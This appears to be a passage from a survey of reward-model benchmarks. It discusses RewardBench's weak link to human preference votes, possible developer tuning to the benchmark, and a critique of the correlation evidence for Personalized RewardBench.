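Frick and colleagues report that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results in the human votes. This may be partly because the benchmark was popular enough for developers to tune their models to it. Malik and colleagues suggest that some did, having found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. Such tuning could also favor models that pick up the length patterns in RewardBench's labels. But training and testing a language model for every reward model is expensive, so such comparisons cover few reward models, and adding another can easily change the result.

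### Preferences of individual users

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask whether a benchmark can predict how well a reward model serves individual users. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one response that met the user's known requirements and another that deliberately ignored them. People rated both kinds of response highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the second kind scored somewhat lower. The average ratings for meeting the user's requirements were about 4.9 out of 5 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second. The most accurate evaluator reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area.

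The team then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO, with a policy of only half a billion parameters. An LLM judge graded the results against each user's requirements. The table gives the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on each benchmark and these grades:

| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalised subset | 0.09 | 0.03 |
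| PRISM, personalised subset | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The correlations for Ma and colleagues' benchmark are higher than those for the older sets, but they do not justify the strong conclusion that accuracy on the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six reward models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper's confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy are narrow because there are many test pairs, and they do not account for the small number of reward models.

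The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the judge graded the trained policies on the same kind of user requirements that the team used to build the test pairs. The older sets record other people's preferences on other questions. A fairer test would use many more reward models and have the users themselves choose between the trained policies' responses.
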